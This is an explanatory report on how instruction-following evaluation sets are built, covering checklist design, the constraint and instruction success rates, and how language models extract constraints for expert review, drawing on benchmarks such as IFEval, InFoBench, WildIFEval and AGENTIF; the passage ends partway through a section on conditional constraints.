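# Building instruction-following evaluation sets: constraint extraction by language models and expert verification

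## What an instruction-following evaluation set contains and why its checklists are hard to write

Instruction following is the ability of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to produce a response that meets a user's requirements, such as a length, a format, a tone, or a fact to include. Researchers measure it with evaluation sets, or benchmarks, which pair each prompt with a checklist of the requirements a good response must meet. They run a model on every prompt, check each response against the prompt's checklist, and report how many requirements the model met. Accurate checklists are much harder to obtain than prompts, which people send to chatbots all day.

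Take a short request from the manager of an apartment building:

> Write a notice telling residents that the water will be off on Tuesday from 9 to 12. Keep it under 80 words and don't alarm anyone.

Each requirement in this prompt that a response can meet or fail to meet is a constraint. The checklist restates those constraints as yes/no items for grading (many papers call it a "rubric", especially when the items carry weights). The tested model, whose instruction following the researcher wants to measure, receives the prompt but not the checklist. Suppose it writes: "Dear residents, URGENT: the water will be cut off on Tuesday from 9 to 12. Fill every container you own now, before it is too late." A judge, usually a second language model, then decides whether the response satisfies each item.

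| Checklist item | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|
| Is the response a notice to the residents? | Yes |
| Does it give the day and hours of the shutoff? | Yes |
| Is it under 80 words? | Yes |
| Does it avoid alarming the residents? | No |

Even these four lines involve choices that affect the score. The day and the hours could have been two items. The checklist could also have included an item on courtesy, since most managers would want a polite notice, although this one did not ask for it.

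### Two success rates

Researchers usually condense the verdicts into one of two numbers. The constraint success rate is the share of all checklist items that the responses satisfy. The instruction success rate is the share of prompts for which the response satisfies every item. Let the set contain $N$ prompts, let prompt $i$ have $m_i$ checklist items, and let $r_{ij}$ be 1 if the response to prompt $i$ satisfies item $j$ and 0 if it does not. Then

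$$\text{constraint success rate} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{m_i} r_{ij}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i}$$

$$\text{instruction success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{m_i} r_{ij}$$

The product in the second formula is 1 only if every factor is 1, so a single miss costs the whole prompt. Here are both rates for a set of three prompts:

| Prompt | Items | Items met | All met? |
|---|---|---|---|
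| The notice about the water | 4 | 3 | No |
| Three one-word names for a bakery | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| A two-sentence summary of an email, in French, for a manager, without the client's name | 5 | 4 | No |

The constraint success rate is (3 + 3 + 4) / (4 + 3 + 5) = 10/12, or 83%. The instruction success rate is 1/3, or 33%. If both misses had been in the French summary, the constraint success rate would still be 83%, but the instruction success rate would be 67%.

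Changing the checklist can change the scores even when the responses stay the same. If the checklist's author forgets the item about alarm, the notice passes, the instruction success rate doubles to 67%, and the constraint success rate rises to 10/11, or 91%. If the author splits the day and the hours into two items, the instruction success rate doesn't change, but the constraint success rate rises slightly to 11/13 because the same requirement now counts twice. In general, adding an item never raises the instruction success rate, and omitting one never lowers it.

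The gap between the two rates is large. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,471 tasks with checklists of up to 20 items. The models satisfied 90.6% of the items on average but fully passed only 53.0% to 76.5% of the tasks, depending on the model. Tasks in this part of ComplexIF have 6.8 items on average, and if misses were independent, about 51% of such tasks would pass (0.906 to the power 6.8). All 14 models did better than that, probably because misses cluster on the difficult tasks, though the uneven length of the checklists must also account for part of the difference. Tasks with one to three items passed 75.7% of the time and tasks with 15 to 20 items only 28.3%, while the share of items met stayed between 84% and 93%. Instruction success rates are therefore not comparable between sets with short checklists and sets with long ones.

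### Choosing the constraints before the prompt

The older way to get a dependable checklist is to write it first and fit the prompt to it. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark IFEval this way in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. They drew up 25 types of constraint that a short program can check, such as a minimum number of words, a required keyword, a fixed closing phrase or a ban on commas. To make the 541 prompts, they first added one to three randomly selected constraints to a plain request. They then used a language model to find illogical prompts, removed those, and used a model to vary the wording of the rest. Finally, they checked and edited every prompt by hand.

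IFEval's builders put the constraints into each prompt and kept a list of them, so nobody has to extract them afterward. The checking program gives the same result every time, but it can be wrong in edge cases. If a user asks for an email that ends with a certain postscript and the model puts the postscript in bold, a plain text match fails because of the asterisks used for bolding. Zhou and colleagues therefore reported a strict score and a loose one. For the loose score, the program checks eight versions of each response, removing the bold and italic marks, the first line and the last line in every combination, and accepts the response if any version passes. This corrects the postscript error but also accepts some responses that exceed a word limit, since deleting a line shortens the text.

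In November 2023, GPT-4's instruction success rate on IFEval was 76.89% by the strict check, and its constraint success rate was 83.57%. The IFEval paper calls these "prompt-level accuracy" and "inst-level accuracy". Xu and colleagues note that frontier models now score near the ceiling on IFEval.

Part of that rise came from models overfitting to the test. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) wrote 58 new program-checkable constraint types and added them to real user prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Annotators confirmed that the constraint suited the request in each of the 300 resulting prompts. On this benchmark, IFBench, then-leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%, although only the constraints had changed. Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval's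 25 constraint types. Newer models have closed much of the gap. The technical report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) gives IFBench scores from 57.67% to 82.94% for seven recent models, and the top score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* leaderboard is 83.3%.

Program-checked sets can still be made difficult. When Xu and colleagues spread up to three IFBench constraints over conversations of four to ten user turns, the strongest model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed only 48.4% of the tasks. The more serious weakness of the method is that it leaves some requirements unchecked. In one IFEval prompt, the user asks who built the first artificial ice rink, requests the name, location and year, and sets a limit of 487 words. The program checks only the word limit, so a response that named the wrong builder, or none at all, would pass.

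When Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters by rewarding it for satisfying program-checked constraints, its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general response quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. They also observed that models trained in this way tend to prioritize the constraint over the task. For example, when asked for a tiramisu recipe in which no word occurs twice, such a model will avoid repeating words at the expense of the recipe.

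### Why real prompts need someone to read them

Real users state their constraints in their own words and mix them with background. Few of these constraints are the kind a program can check. Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM*, found that only 6.3% of the constraints in their set of real requests matched any of IFEval's 25 types, and that 11 of the types never occurred. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, likewise argue that program-checkable instructions do not represent real use. In the notice about the water, a program could check the word count. It could also search for "Tuesday", but it would find the word even in a notice that moved the shutoff from Tuesday to Wednesday. A word search could not check whether the notice avoids causing alarm.

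A builder who wants to use program checks on real requests therefore has to discard the users' own constraints. Xu and colleagues do this in the program-checked half of ComplexIF: a language model removes every output requirement from the original request, and the pipeline then adds constraints from IFBench to the topic that remains. This is a reasonable way to make a hard test, but it does not measure whether a model gives people what they asked for.

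To measure that, someone has to read the prompt and list what the user requires. Some requirements are not written as sentences. The prompts in *AGENTIF* (2025), for instance, include constraints that only the user's examples convey. The builder also can't rely on a program for fixed verdicts, at least on items about meaning or tone. When Xu and colleagues had three judges grade the same responses, a model's score varied by 7.1 points on average depending on the judge, though the ranking of the models hardly changed. On single items, agreement between two judges was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.53 to 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

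### InFoBench and the question of who wrote its questions

*INFOBENCH* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduced InFoBench, an early set built on yes/no questions instead of programs, with 500 instructions and 2,250 questions. The Easy Set has 252 instructions with an average of 2.74 questions each, and the Hard Set has 248 with an average of 6.29. One Hard Set prompt is a request for ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten customers, five positive and five negative, each with a numbered label, followed by a two-sentence summary. Its eight questions cover points such as the number of reviews, the length of each one, the labels and whether the summary captures the overall sentiment. The main score, the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio, has the same formula as the constraint success rate.

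Breaking an instruction into questions made human graders agree more. Three experts graded responses to 50 of the instructions twice, first with a single score from 1 to 5 and then question by question. Qin and colleagues measured how much the experts agreed on which of two models ranked higher. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement for more than two graders, was 0.284 with the single score and 0.532 with the questions, a large difference but from a small sample.

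Human experts wrote the InFoBench questions, though later papers disagree about where they came from. In the InFoBench paper, Qin and colleagues state that a subject matter expert wrote each instruction together with its requirements and a second expert validated them. The two continued until they agreed that the instruction was natural and that each requirement was clear and atomic, meaning that it tested only one thing. (The Easy Set draws on an earlier dataset, so there the experts presumably contributed just the questions.) Qin and colleagues list the manual writing as a limitation because it kept the set small, and they leave automatic decomposition to future work. Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Instruction Following*, write that the InFoBench team generated the questions with a language model, while Ferraz and colleagues list them as crowdsourced. *Are Checklists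 Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) treats them as human-written and compares them with generated ones. The confusion may have arisen because GPT-4 and crowd workers do appear in the InFoBench paper, but as graders who answered the questions.

Even with two experts per instruction, some checklist questions are flawed. One question about the hotel reviews combines two requirements, the number of reviews and whether they come from different customers. In the Easy Set, one instruction requests a questionnaire to help hotel guests write reviews, and a checklist question for it is whether the questionnaire is helpful. Qin and colleagues concede that people will not easily agree on what counts as helpful.

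Errors of this kind matter even more in InFoBench because the judge, GPT-4, did not see the instruction. It received the response, any input text the user had supplied, and the questions one after another. InFoBench left out the instruction on the assumption that the questions already covered everything in it, so the judge could not notice a requirement that the experts had overlooked.

Qin and colleagues reported that three experts took a total of 24 hours to grade five models' responses to 50 instructions, at a cost of $1,416. GPT-4 did the same work in one hour for $19.40 and matched the experts' majority verdict on 89% of the questions. These prices and models date from 2023 and early 2024, but even then grading had become cheap, while writing the questions still took two experts for every instruction.

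Builders of later sets have also tried to reduce the work of writing checklists. Commonly, a language model, the extractor, reads each prompt and drafts its checklist. A reviewer with expertise in the prompt's subject or in annotation then corrects the draft, adds what the extractor missed and deletes what does not belong. Ferraz and colleagues did roughly this, using GPT-4 as the extractor and manually inspecting the 302 instructions in their test set. After the review, the tested model responds to the prompts and the judge scores its responses against the revised checklists. The checklists are fixed by then, so any mistake the reviewer left in counts for or against every model tested.

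## What counts as a constraint

Users mix constraints with background, so an extractor or reviewer first has to separate the two. Ferraz and colleagues divide a prompt into three parts.

| Part | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The main thing the user wants the model to do | Summarize the key findings of a research paper |
| Context | Information that helps with the task, including any text to work on | The paper |
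| Constraints | Conditions on the output, such as its length, format, content or style | At most 150 words; a focus on the main contributions; a formal, concise style |

Only the constraints become checklist items. Ferraz and colleagues separated the task from the context during extraction only because GPT-4 made fewer mistakes that way, and they rejoined the two afterward.

The boundary between task and constraint depends partly on wording. One user in the dataset asks for 10 vocabulary words from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and the number counts as a constraint. Another wants an executive summary of a grant proposal that focuses on the marketing manager's role. That focus stays in the task, although it would count as a constraint under the table above, and none of the three checklist items covers it.

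Builders differ in how they score a response that fails at the main task. Ferraz and colleagues tell the judge that a constraint is not satisfied if the response does not perform the main task. In *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024) instead treat completing the basic task as a separate constraint, which they call "helpfulness". The task was also a separate item, the first, in the checklist for the water notice. Suppose a model answers the building manager with a calm 60-word poem that gives the day and the hours. If the task is one of the four checklist items, the poem meets the other three and scores 75%. Under Ferraz and colleagues' rule it scores zero, which the manager would probably think is right.

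Checklists can also include context that isn't a constraint. A user whose company makes professional headshots for remote teams asks for a content strategy, and one checklist item is that the headshots are for remote teams. This is a fact about the company, and almost any content strategy would satisfy it. Canaverde and colleagues screen out such sentences by asking language models whether each candidate restricts the output and whether it applies to the task. They also accept only linguistic guidelines, style rules, format specifications and number limits. This excludes requests to include particular content, the largest named category in Ferraz and colleagues' data at 26.4% of constraints.

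*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) contains a rougher test, under which an instruction counts as a constraint if someone can write a second instruction that is impossible to satisfy together with it. "Respond in English" passes because it conflicts with "Respond in French", while a mere task description fails because it has no such conflicting instruction. The test is too strict to serve as a definition because it also rejects requirements about specialist knowledge, which are hard to contradict meaningfully.

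### Wishes and conditions

Users often soften what they ask for. In an example from Ferraz and colleagues' extraction prompt, a user requests a rap about AI taking over the world and adds that it "would be cool" if it had a catchy chorus. The prompt's sample answer lists this as an item saying the song "may" have such a chorus. A rap without a chorus still complies with "may", so a judge who reads the item literally will pass every response. This raises the score of a rap that meets two of the four firm requirements from 50% to 60%. If the judge instead reads "may" as "must", the model is penalized for leaving out something optional.

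The builder can drop the wish or give it less weight. In *PRBench* (2025), a set of finance and law prompts, experts give each item a whole-number weight from -10 to 10, excluding 0, with 8 to 10 for critical requirements. If the rap's four firm requirements each had a weight of 8 and the chorus a weight of 2, leaving out the chorus would lower the score by 2/34, or 6%, instead of 20%.

Weights can be wrong, however. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics put more weight on the less essential items, though GPT-5.5, simulating a panel of experts, judged which items were essential. Weights also don't help with the instruction success rate, for which the builder still has to decide whether a rap without a chorus passes.

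Conditional rules raise a different problem, since only part of what the user wrote applies. One of Wen and colleagues' prompts requests an introduction to the *Mona Lisa*, in English if the painting contains an animal and in Chinese otherwise. The condition depends only on the prompt, so the checklist's author can settle it in advance and ask whether the introduction is in Chinese. If the author copies the whole rule into the checklist instead, the judge has to work out the required language again for every response.

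Wen and colleagues add a question about whether the response took the correct branch, and they make every other item in the branch depend on it. If $r_q$ is the judge's verdict on question $q$ and $Dep(q)$ is the set of questions on which it depends, the final verdict is

$$r'_q = r_q \wedge \bigwedge_{p \in Dep(q)} r_p$$

so a "no" on the branch turns every item in it into a "no". If the Chinese introduction also had to be under 100 words, a 90-word introduction in English would fail both items. This seems harsh, but it brought the scores closer to human opinion. When people compared pairs of responses, the automatic scores agreed with them 61.4% of the time with the dependency rule and 57.4% without it.

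Other conditions depend on the response. When a user writes "if you mention prices, give them in euros", a response without prices neither follows the rule nor breaks it. Counting the item as satisfied rewards a model for not mentioning prices. Excluding the item from that response's total removes this reward, but different models are then scored on different numbers of items.

### Constraints that the prompt does not state

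Examples in a prompt can imply rules. Ferraz and colleagues quote a prompt in which the owner of a vacation rental website asks for headlines of four to six words, each with a verb and with alliteration in at least half of the words. The owner gives two examples, "Get Away to Galveston" and "Sleep Soundly in Seattle". Both name the city, though the owner doesn't state this as a requirement.

Both examples also have exactly four words, begin with a verb and end with the city. The headlines don't have to be four words long, because the owner allows up to six. It is unclear from the request whether the verb must come first or the city last. Even naming the city may not be required, since the owner wants a table that already lists the city beside each headline. With only two examples, a checklist's author has to guess which shared features the owner cared about.

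The purpose or audience of a request can also imply constraints. In an example from *RubricBench* (2026), a walking tour for the elderly needs rest breaks and accessible routes. *ImpRIF* (2026) defines implicit constraints more narrowly, as those the model must infer through knowledge, logic or arithmetic. For instance, if a prompt asks for as many bullet points as there are planets in the solar system, the response needs eight. Anyone who knows the planets will agree on that number, but two careful readers might well disagree about how many rest breaks the tour needs. Most of the controversy over implicit constraints concerns cases like the tour.

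### Conflicts and impossible requests

Two explicit constraints can contradict each other. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email that must contain exactly five sentences and also at least ten. It excludes ambiguous cases, such as an email that must be "brief" and have 150 to 200 words, because "brief" has no exact length limit.

If the checklist includes both halves of a contradiction, every model fails the prompt, and with ten items the best possible constraint success rate is 90%. The checklist also gives a low score to the most useful response. He et al. prefer a model that points out the contradiction and asks the user which length to use, but that response would fail nearly every item because it contains no email.

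Few models respond that way. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best model in He and colleagues' test, alerted the user in 45% of cases, and GPT-4o simply wrote the text in 97.5% of cases with one or two conflicts. Both could usually recognize a conflict when asked whether there was one, with F1 scores (a combined measure of missed conflicts and false alarms) of 87.3% and 84.9%. *VCIFBench* (2026), which tests models on instructions about videos, reports a similar pattern. In 94.1% of the responses to conflicting instructions that it analyzes, the model attempted the task without noticing the problem, and in 60.5% it met a convenient subset of the constraints.

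Some conflicts in VCIFBench involve three constraints, any two of which are compatible. For example, a text cannot have three paragraphs, at least 50 words in each paragraph, and at most 120 words in total. An extractor or reviewer who compares constraints only in pairs will miss such conflicts.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) counts a combination of constraints as impossible only if there is a logical proof, because difficult prompts are easily mistaken for impossible ones. For example, a prompt cannot be satisfied if it bans a letter and requires words that contain it. Such prompts also occur by accident, and Ferraz and colleagues note that IFEval includes some unachievable constraints.

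*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of advice, uses "hard constraint" for an obstacle in the user's situation, such as a lack of savings. Graders score how well a response acknowledges the obstacle from 0 to 3, or mark the question "not applicable" if the prompt has no obstacle. A response that tells a user without savings to set money aside each month, without explaining how, gets 0, and one that mentions the obstacle but plays it down gets 1. In Ferraz and colleagues' terms, however, the obstacle is part of the context, and the constraint is that the response must address it.

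The same approach works for contradictions. The builder can replace the two incompatible items with a single item on whether the response tells the user about the conflict. Deleting the prompt is simpler, but real users contradict themselves, and a set without such prompts can't be used to test how a model handles contradictions.

### How finely to split a request

Like the InFoBench experts, most checklist writers want atomic items, with one requirement each. Another example in Ferraz and colleagues' extraction prompt includes items that are not atomic. A user requests a blog post about toasters that answers eleven questions, and the sample answer has only eight items because three of them merge two questions each: lifespan with how often to replace a toaster, electricity use with wattage, and where Mueller appliances come from with whether they come from China.

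Take two posts that each leave two questions unanswered:

| Unanswered questions | Score on eleven separate items | Score on eight merged items |
|---|---|---|
| Lifespan and replacement | 9/11 = 82% | 7/8 = 88% |
| Replacement and wattage | 9/11 = 82% | 6/8 = 75% |

Merging raises one post's score and lowers the other's, so two posts that tie on the separate items end up 12.5 points apart, even though neither follows the request better. This happens because the merged score depends on how many items the unanswered questions fall into, rather than on how many questions the post leaves unanswered.

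These figures assume that the judge requires a post to satisfy both halves of a merged item. If the judge accepts one half, the post without replacement or wattage scores 8/8 and counts as a complete success. Ferraz and colleagues' dataset lists ten items for the same toaster request and merges only the two questions about where Mueller appliances come from. Both posts score 80% on that list.

Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, measured the effect of splitting on HealthBench Professional, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. They split items that contained a list, kept each item's total weight the same, and had the same judge regrade the same responses. In the toaster example, keeping the total weight the same would make each half of a merged pair worth half an item. Both posts would then score 7/8 and tie again, and no topic would gain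 weight merely because it has two items.

Splitting items that required "all of" a list raised scores by 18.9 points in the conversations with such items, because responses got credit for the parts they covered. Splitting items that required "at least one of" a list lowered scores by 8 to 16 points. Over the whole benchmark, the scores of six models fell by 0.6 to 2.9 points, depending on the model and the judge, and their ranking stayed the same. Bundling requirements into one item therefore seems to distort absolute scores more than comparisons between models, at least when the models are as far apart as these six.

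Dixit and Hosseini recommend splitting a list into separate items, whether it requires "all of" its elements or "any of" them. This is good advice for "all of" lists. But an item that accepts any one of three brands is a single constraint that can be met in three ways, and splitting it penalizes a response for not naming all three. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that the author may have intended the original wording.

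Splitting also has no natural stopping point. The authoring rules in *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, split an item about the god of war into one about the name Ares and one about his parents, Zeus and Hera. A stricter author could split the second item again, with one item for each parent. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of office work, limits each item to one test, except when the item requires both a point and the reason for it, because the point alone is not the insight the author wants.

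Ferraz and colleagues tell their reviewers to split unrelated constraints and otherwise use common sense. A workable version of this is to split an item when a response could easily meet one half and fail the other, and the user would care about the difference. Electricity use and wattage should then be separate items. The two Mueller questions can stay together, because stating where the appliances come from also answers whether they come from China.

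### Four faults in a checklist

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) lists four common faults in checklists written by language models: too little splitting, too much splitting, spurious criteria and missing constraints. Its example is a prompt that asks for exactly three bullet points about Paris, without the word "travel". A good checklist has three items: whether there are exactly three bullet points, whether each is about Paris, and whether the response avoids "travel".

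The table below applies that checklist and four faulty ones to a response with three bullet points about Paris, one of which contains the word "travel". The items illustrating too little splitting and the spurious criterion come from Dash and colleagues. The items for the other two faults are analogous examples written for this report.

| Checklist | Items met | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The three good items | 2 of 3 | 67% |
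| Too little splitting: "mentions Paris and uses three bullet points" is one item | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Too much splitting: a separate item asks whether each bullet point is about Paris | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Spurious criterion: an added item asks whether the response is engaging, and the judge says yes | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Missing constraint: no item on the word "travel" | 2 of 2 | 100% |

The same response scores anywhere from 50% to 100%. Only omitting the constraint turns this failure into a complete success. A spurious criterion can turn a success into a failure, when a response meets everything the user asked for but the judge finds it dull. The merged item is also weaker than the two it replaces, because a response could still pass if it mentioned Paris once and spent the other two bullet points on Rome.

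Dash and colleagues use checklists to train models, with the share of satisfied items as the reward, and their results show how much checklist quality can matter. They trained a model that scored 73.89% on IFEval before training, using prompts whose true constraints they knew and the same judge each time. The model reached 75.07% with checklists it had written itself before training, 82.41% with checklists from the stronger model DeepSeek R1, and 85.90% with the true constraints. The comparison covers only constraints that a program can check, and it does not separate the effects of the four faults.

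Aich and colleagues give a longer list of nine faults, which adds vague wording, items a judge cannot verify, and wrong weights, among others. They also deliberately damaged 60 expert-written rubrics to see how quality measures would change. Merging items raised one measure, the average relevance of the items, because each merged item covered more of what mattered. A builder who picks checklists by average relevance will therefore tend to pick ones whose items should have been split further.

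### Explicit constraints only, or implicit ones too?

Whether an item is spurious or a missing constraint often depends on whether the checklist should include implicit constraints. The argument for leaving them out is that anyone can verify an explicit constraint by pointing to the user's words. Dash and colleagues lean this way, since they prompt the extractor to exclude every question that is not absolutely essential, even if a "yes" would suggest a better response.

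Dixit and Hosseini's results show how hard it is to agree on requirements the user didn't state. They had five language models look for faults in the criteria that physicians wrote for HealthBench Professional. The models agreed closely on whether responses met the criteria (a kappa of 0.74 to 0.88) but very little on which criteria were faulty (0.08 to 0.30, depending on the fault). GPT-5.4 judged that 65.4% of the criteria were misaligned with the request or too rigid, and that 97.7% of the conversations lacked a criterion that the prompt implied. These are models' opinions, not clinicians', but they suggest that a search for implied requirements will nearly always turn up another one.

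The strongest objection to a checklist that includes only explicit constraints is that a useless response can get full marks. A walking tour for the elderly could include 400 stairs and no benches and still satisfy every stated requirement.

Such failures also distinguish one model from another, which is the main argument for adding implicit constraints. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested 60 plausible requirements across three tasks, stating some in the prompt and omitting the rest. Models often met the unstated requirements, but inconsistently, and this behavior was more likely to get worse when a model was updated. A checklist of only explicit constraints would not detect the change. Users cannot solve the problem by stating every requirement, because performance fell when a single prompt included them all.

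However, a checklist with implicit constraints may measure how well a response matches its author's preferences more than how well it follows the user's instructions. For instance, an item on courtesy would take a point off a curt notice about the water, although the manager may prefer it curt.

This objection is convincing for preferences a user might have, but much less so for requirements that follow from what the user wrote. An author can separate the two by including an implicit item only if specific words in the prompt support it and failing it would defeat the purpose of the request. Rest breaks qualify because of the word "elderly", but nothing in the manager's message supports courtesy. Some cases will remain doubtful, so it also helps to label each item as explicit or implicit and score the two groups separately. Readers who distrust the implicit items can then ignore them.

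## How language models extract constraints from a prompt

In the simplest extraction method, a language model receives instructions, a few worked examples and the prompt in a single call, and returns a list of constraints. In *WILDIFEVAL*, Lior, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a large evaluation set this way, using an extraction prompt adapted from Ferraz and colleagues. The extraction prompt contains five requests, each already divided into task, context and constraints, and a sixth for the model to divide in the same format.

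In one of the five examples, a user asks for a 150-word paragraph about epidermolysis bullosa, a genetic skin disease, in English that people without medical training can understand. The sample answer gives the paragraph about the disease as the task and lists five constraints: the clinical features, the most common genetic causes, the inheritance pattern, simple language, and a length of "around 150 words", although the user did not write "around". The examples influence how freely the extractor paraphrases as well as how it formats its answer, so a small change in meaning in one of them can recur in thousands of checklists.

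### Real requests at scale

Lior and colleagues started from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people try out language models. They took the first message of each conversation and removed coding tasks, toxic messages and non-English messages. Llama 3.1 405B then judged whether each remaining request contained constraints. For the first version of the set, they kept the 10% of requests for which the model gave the highest probability to "yes". This cutoff removes a lot of noise, but it probably favors requests whose constraints are easy to spot.

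In the March 2025 version of WildIFEval, Llama 3.1 70B extracted 29,874 distinct constraints from 11,813 requests. In the current version, from October 2025, GPT-4o extracted 24,731 distinct constraints from 7,523 requests, at a cost of about $130. InFoBench, which was written by hand, has 500 requests.

For the March version, annotators rated the extraction for only 100 requests, less than 1% of the set, on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 4.71 for correctness, 4.64 for completeness and 4.77 for the independence of the constraints. An average of 4.64 could mean that 36 of the 100 lists scored 4 and the rest scored 5, or that 12 scored 2 and the rest scored 5, which would be much worse for the benchmark. Lior and colleagues report no such check for the current version, and the old ratings do not apply to it because it uses a different model to extract constraints.

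Several sample entries in the current version are incomplete:

| Request | Constraints on the list | Missing from the list |
|---|---|---|
| A story about a man who wakes up as his wife, covering only the first hour, with a lot of dialogue and detail | A lot of dialogue; a lot of detail | Only the first hour |
| A rap battle with one verse per turn, a hostile tone and complex rhymes | Hostile tone; complex rhymes | One verse per turn |
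| Fifty descriptions of a photo as a list, in English, above 150 words | What the photo shows; fifty descriptions as a list | English; above 150 words |

The extractor may have left these requirements in the task, which WildIFEval does not grade separately. Either way, a set of ten-word descriptions would not violate any item on the last list.

Other requirements appear twice in the same checklist. One user wants a study plan that uses only courses from a given list, and the checklist has one item for using only listed courses and another for not including unlisted ones. A plan with one unlisted course therefore fails two of the eight items.

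### Splitting a long prompt into blocks

Extraction gets harder as prompts get longer. The benchmark *AGENTIF* covers AI agents, programs in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks. An agent's developer writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. *AGENTIF* combines the system prompts of 50 agents, 40 from the code-sharing site GitHub and 10 from industry, with about 20 user queries each. The resulting 707 instructions average 1,723 words and contain 8,415 constraints in total, or 11.9 per instruction.

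Because direct extraction from such long texts is difficult for language models, the builders worked in stages. GPT-4o did much of the work:

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Write the user queries | GPT-4o, after which annotators rewrote each one |
| Split each instruction into self-contained blocks, such as the task description or the output format | Not stated |
| Extract atomic constraints from each block and label them | GPT-4o |
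| Restore information that a constraint needs from other blocks | Not stated |
| Confirm that each constraint is complete and matches the instruction | Annotators |
| Choose a way to check each constraint and write the check | GPT-4o, after which people reviewed and revised the checks |

Suppose one block of a travel agent's system prompt requires the model to use a hotel search tool, and another block states that the tool accepts dates only as year, month and day. An extractor that reads just the first block will produce a constraint about using the tool but not about the dates. The restoration step adds the date format, so the check can detect a call that uses the wrong format.

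Splitting the prompt into blocks gives the extractor less text to overlook things in, but it can also make the extractor miss exceptions stated in other blocks. If the output block says to answer in English and a later block says to match the user's language, two separate calls will return two incompatible constraints. This situation is common, as about 25% of the instructions in AGENTIF contain meta constraints, which govern other constraints, for example by stating which one has priority. AGENTIF does not compare block-wise extraction with a single call, so it is unclear how much the method helps overall.

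GPT-4o also labels each constraint by how the prompt conveys it. A plain constraint applies to every response, a conditional one applies only in certain cases, and an example-based one follows from a sample output. When the builders tested GPT-4o itself, it satisfied 80.8% of the example-based constraints but only 58.0% of the plain ones. They take this as a sign that models learn well from examples. The score for example-based constraints could also be higher because GPT-4o extracts only the most obvious features of an example, such as its data format, and these are easy to copy.

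### Exact wording and inferred conditions

AGENTIF's extraction prompt requires the extractor to copy the exact wording of the system prompt wherever possible, without rewriting or generalizing. But when a rule is meant only for certain responses and the system prompt doesn't say so, the extractor must infer the condition and rewrite the rule as "If [condition], then [rule]".

Copying an instruction exactly can lose the context that limits when it applies, but adding that context requires the extractor to interpret the prompt. Suppose a travel agent's system prompt has a section on hotels with the line "Give the price per night." Copied without its section, this line applies to every response, so a correct answer about visas fails it. The extractor therefore has to add a condition, such as "if the response recommends a hotel". But it could also add "if the user asks about prices", which is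 nearly as plausible. If a response recommends a hotel without a price to a user who didn't ask for one, it violates the rule under the first condition, but under the second the rule doesn't apply.

The extractor marks a constraint as conditional whether or not the system prompt states the condition, so a reviewer can't tell from the labels which conditions the extractor made up. The reviewer has to search the original prompt, which can be as long as 15,630 words.

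It is better to store a quotation separately from the constraint inferred from it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) does this in a study of coding sessions in which a summary replaces the earlier conversation. The extractor, Claude Sonnet 5, splits compound instructions into atomic constraints and, for each one, gives the user's exact words and the number of the message they come from. A program can then confirm that the quotation is genuine. A reviewer still has to judge whether the quotation supports the constraint, but needs to read only one sentence to decide.

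### Turning constraints into questions and code

A list of constraints cannot grade anything until someone turns each of them into a check. In *AGENTIF*, GPT-4o assigns one of three kinds:

- If a program can check the constraint directly, as with a required keyword, GPT-4o writes a Python function that takes the response and returns true or false.
- If the constraint concerns meaning or tone, GPT-4o writes a yes/no question for the judge.
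- If the constraint concerns the measurable properties of one part of the response, the check uses both. For an abstract of at least 100 words, the judge copies out the abstract and a program counts its words.

The combined check depends on the judge copying the right text. If the judge includes the first lines of the introduction with the abstract, the count will be wrong even though the code is correct.

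A function written in advance also depends on a guess about how responses will be laid out. *ScopeIF* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for 10 titles of eight words each. One model may number the titles, another may put them in a table, and a function written for numbered lines will fail on the table. In the paper's method, the judge writes the counting code after seeing the response. This handles unexpected layouts, but different code may then check two models' responses to the same prompt, which makes an error in the comparison harder to find.

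Purpura and colleagues had a model rewrite InFoBench's yes/no questions as instructions, so that "Is the generated text a post title?" became "Ensure the generated text is a post title". They then added these instructions to the prompts. The average compliance score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 82.59% to 91.50%, and that of Mixtral 8x7B from 81.90% to 91.63%. This may be because finding the requirements in a prompt is a large part of the difficulty of following it, or because the questions contain requirements that the original prompts did not make clear. Either way, including the checklist in the prompt gives the tested model a considerable advantage.

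### Conditional constraints and the denominator

Conditional constraints need a further step. One of AGENTIF's illustrations is the rule that if the output exceeds 100 words, it must include the keyword "paper". The conversion prompt tells GPT-4o to divide such a rule in two:

- **Condition question:** Does the response exceed 100 words?
- **Main constraint:** Include the keyword "paper".

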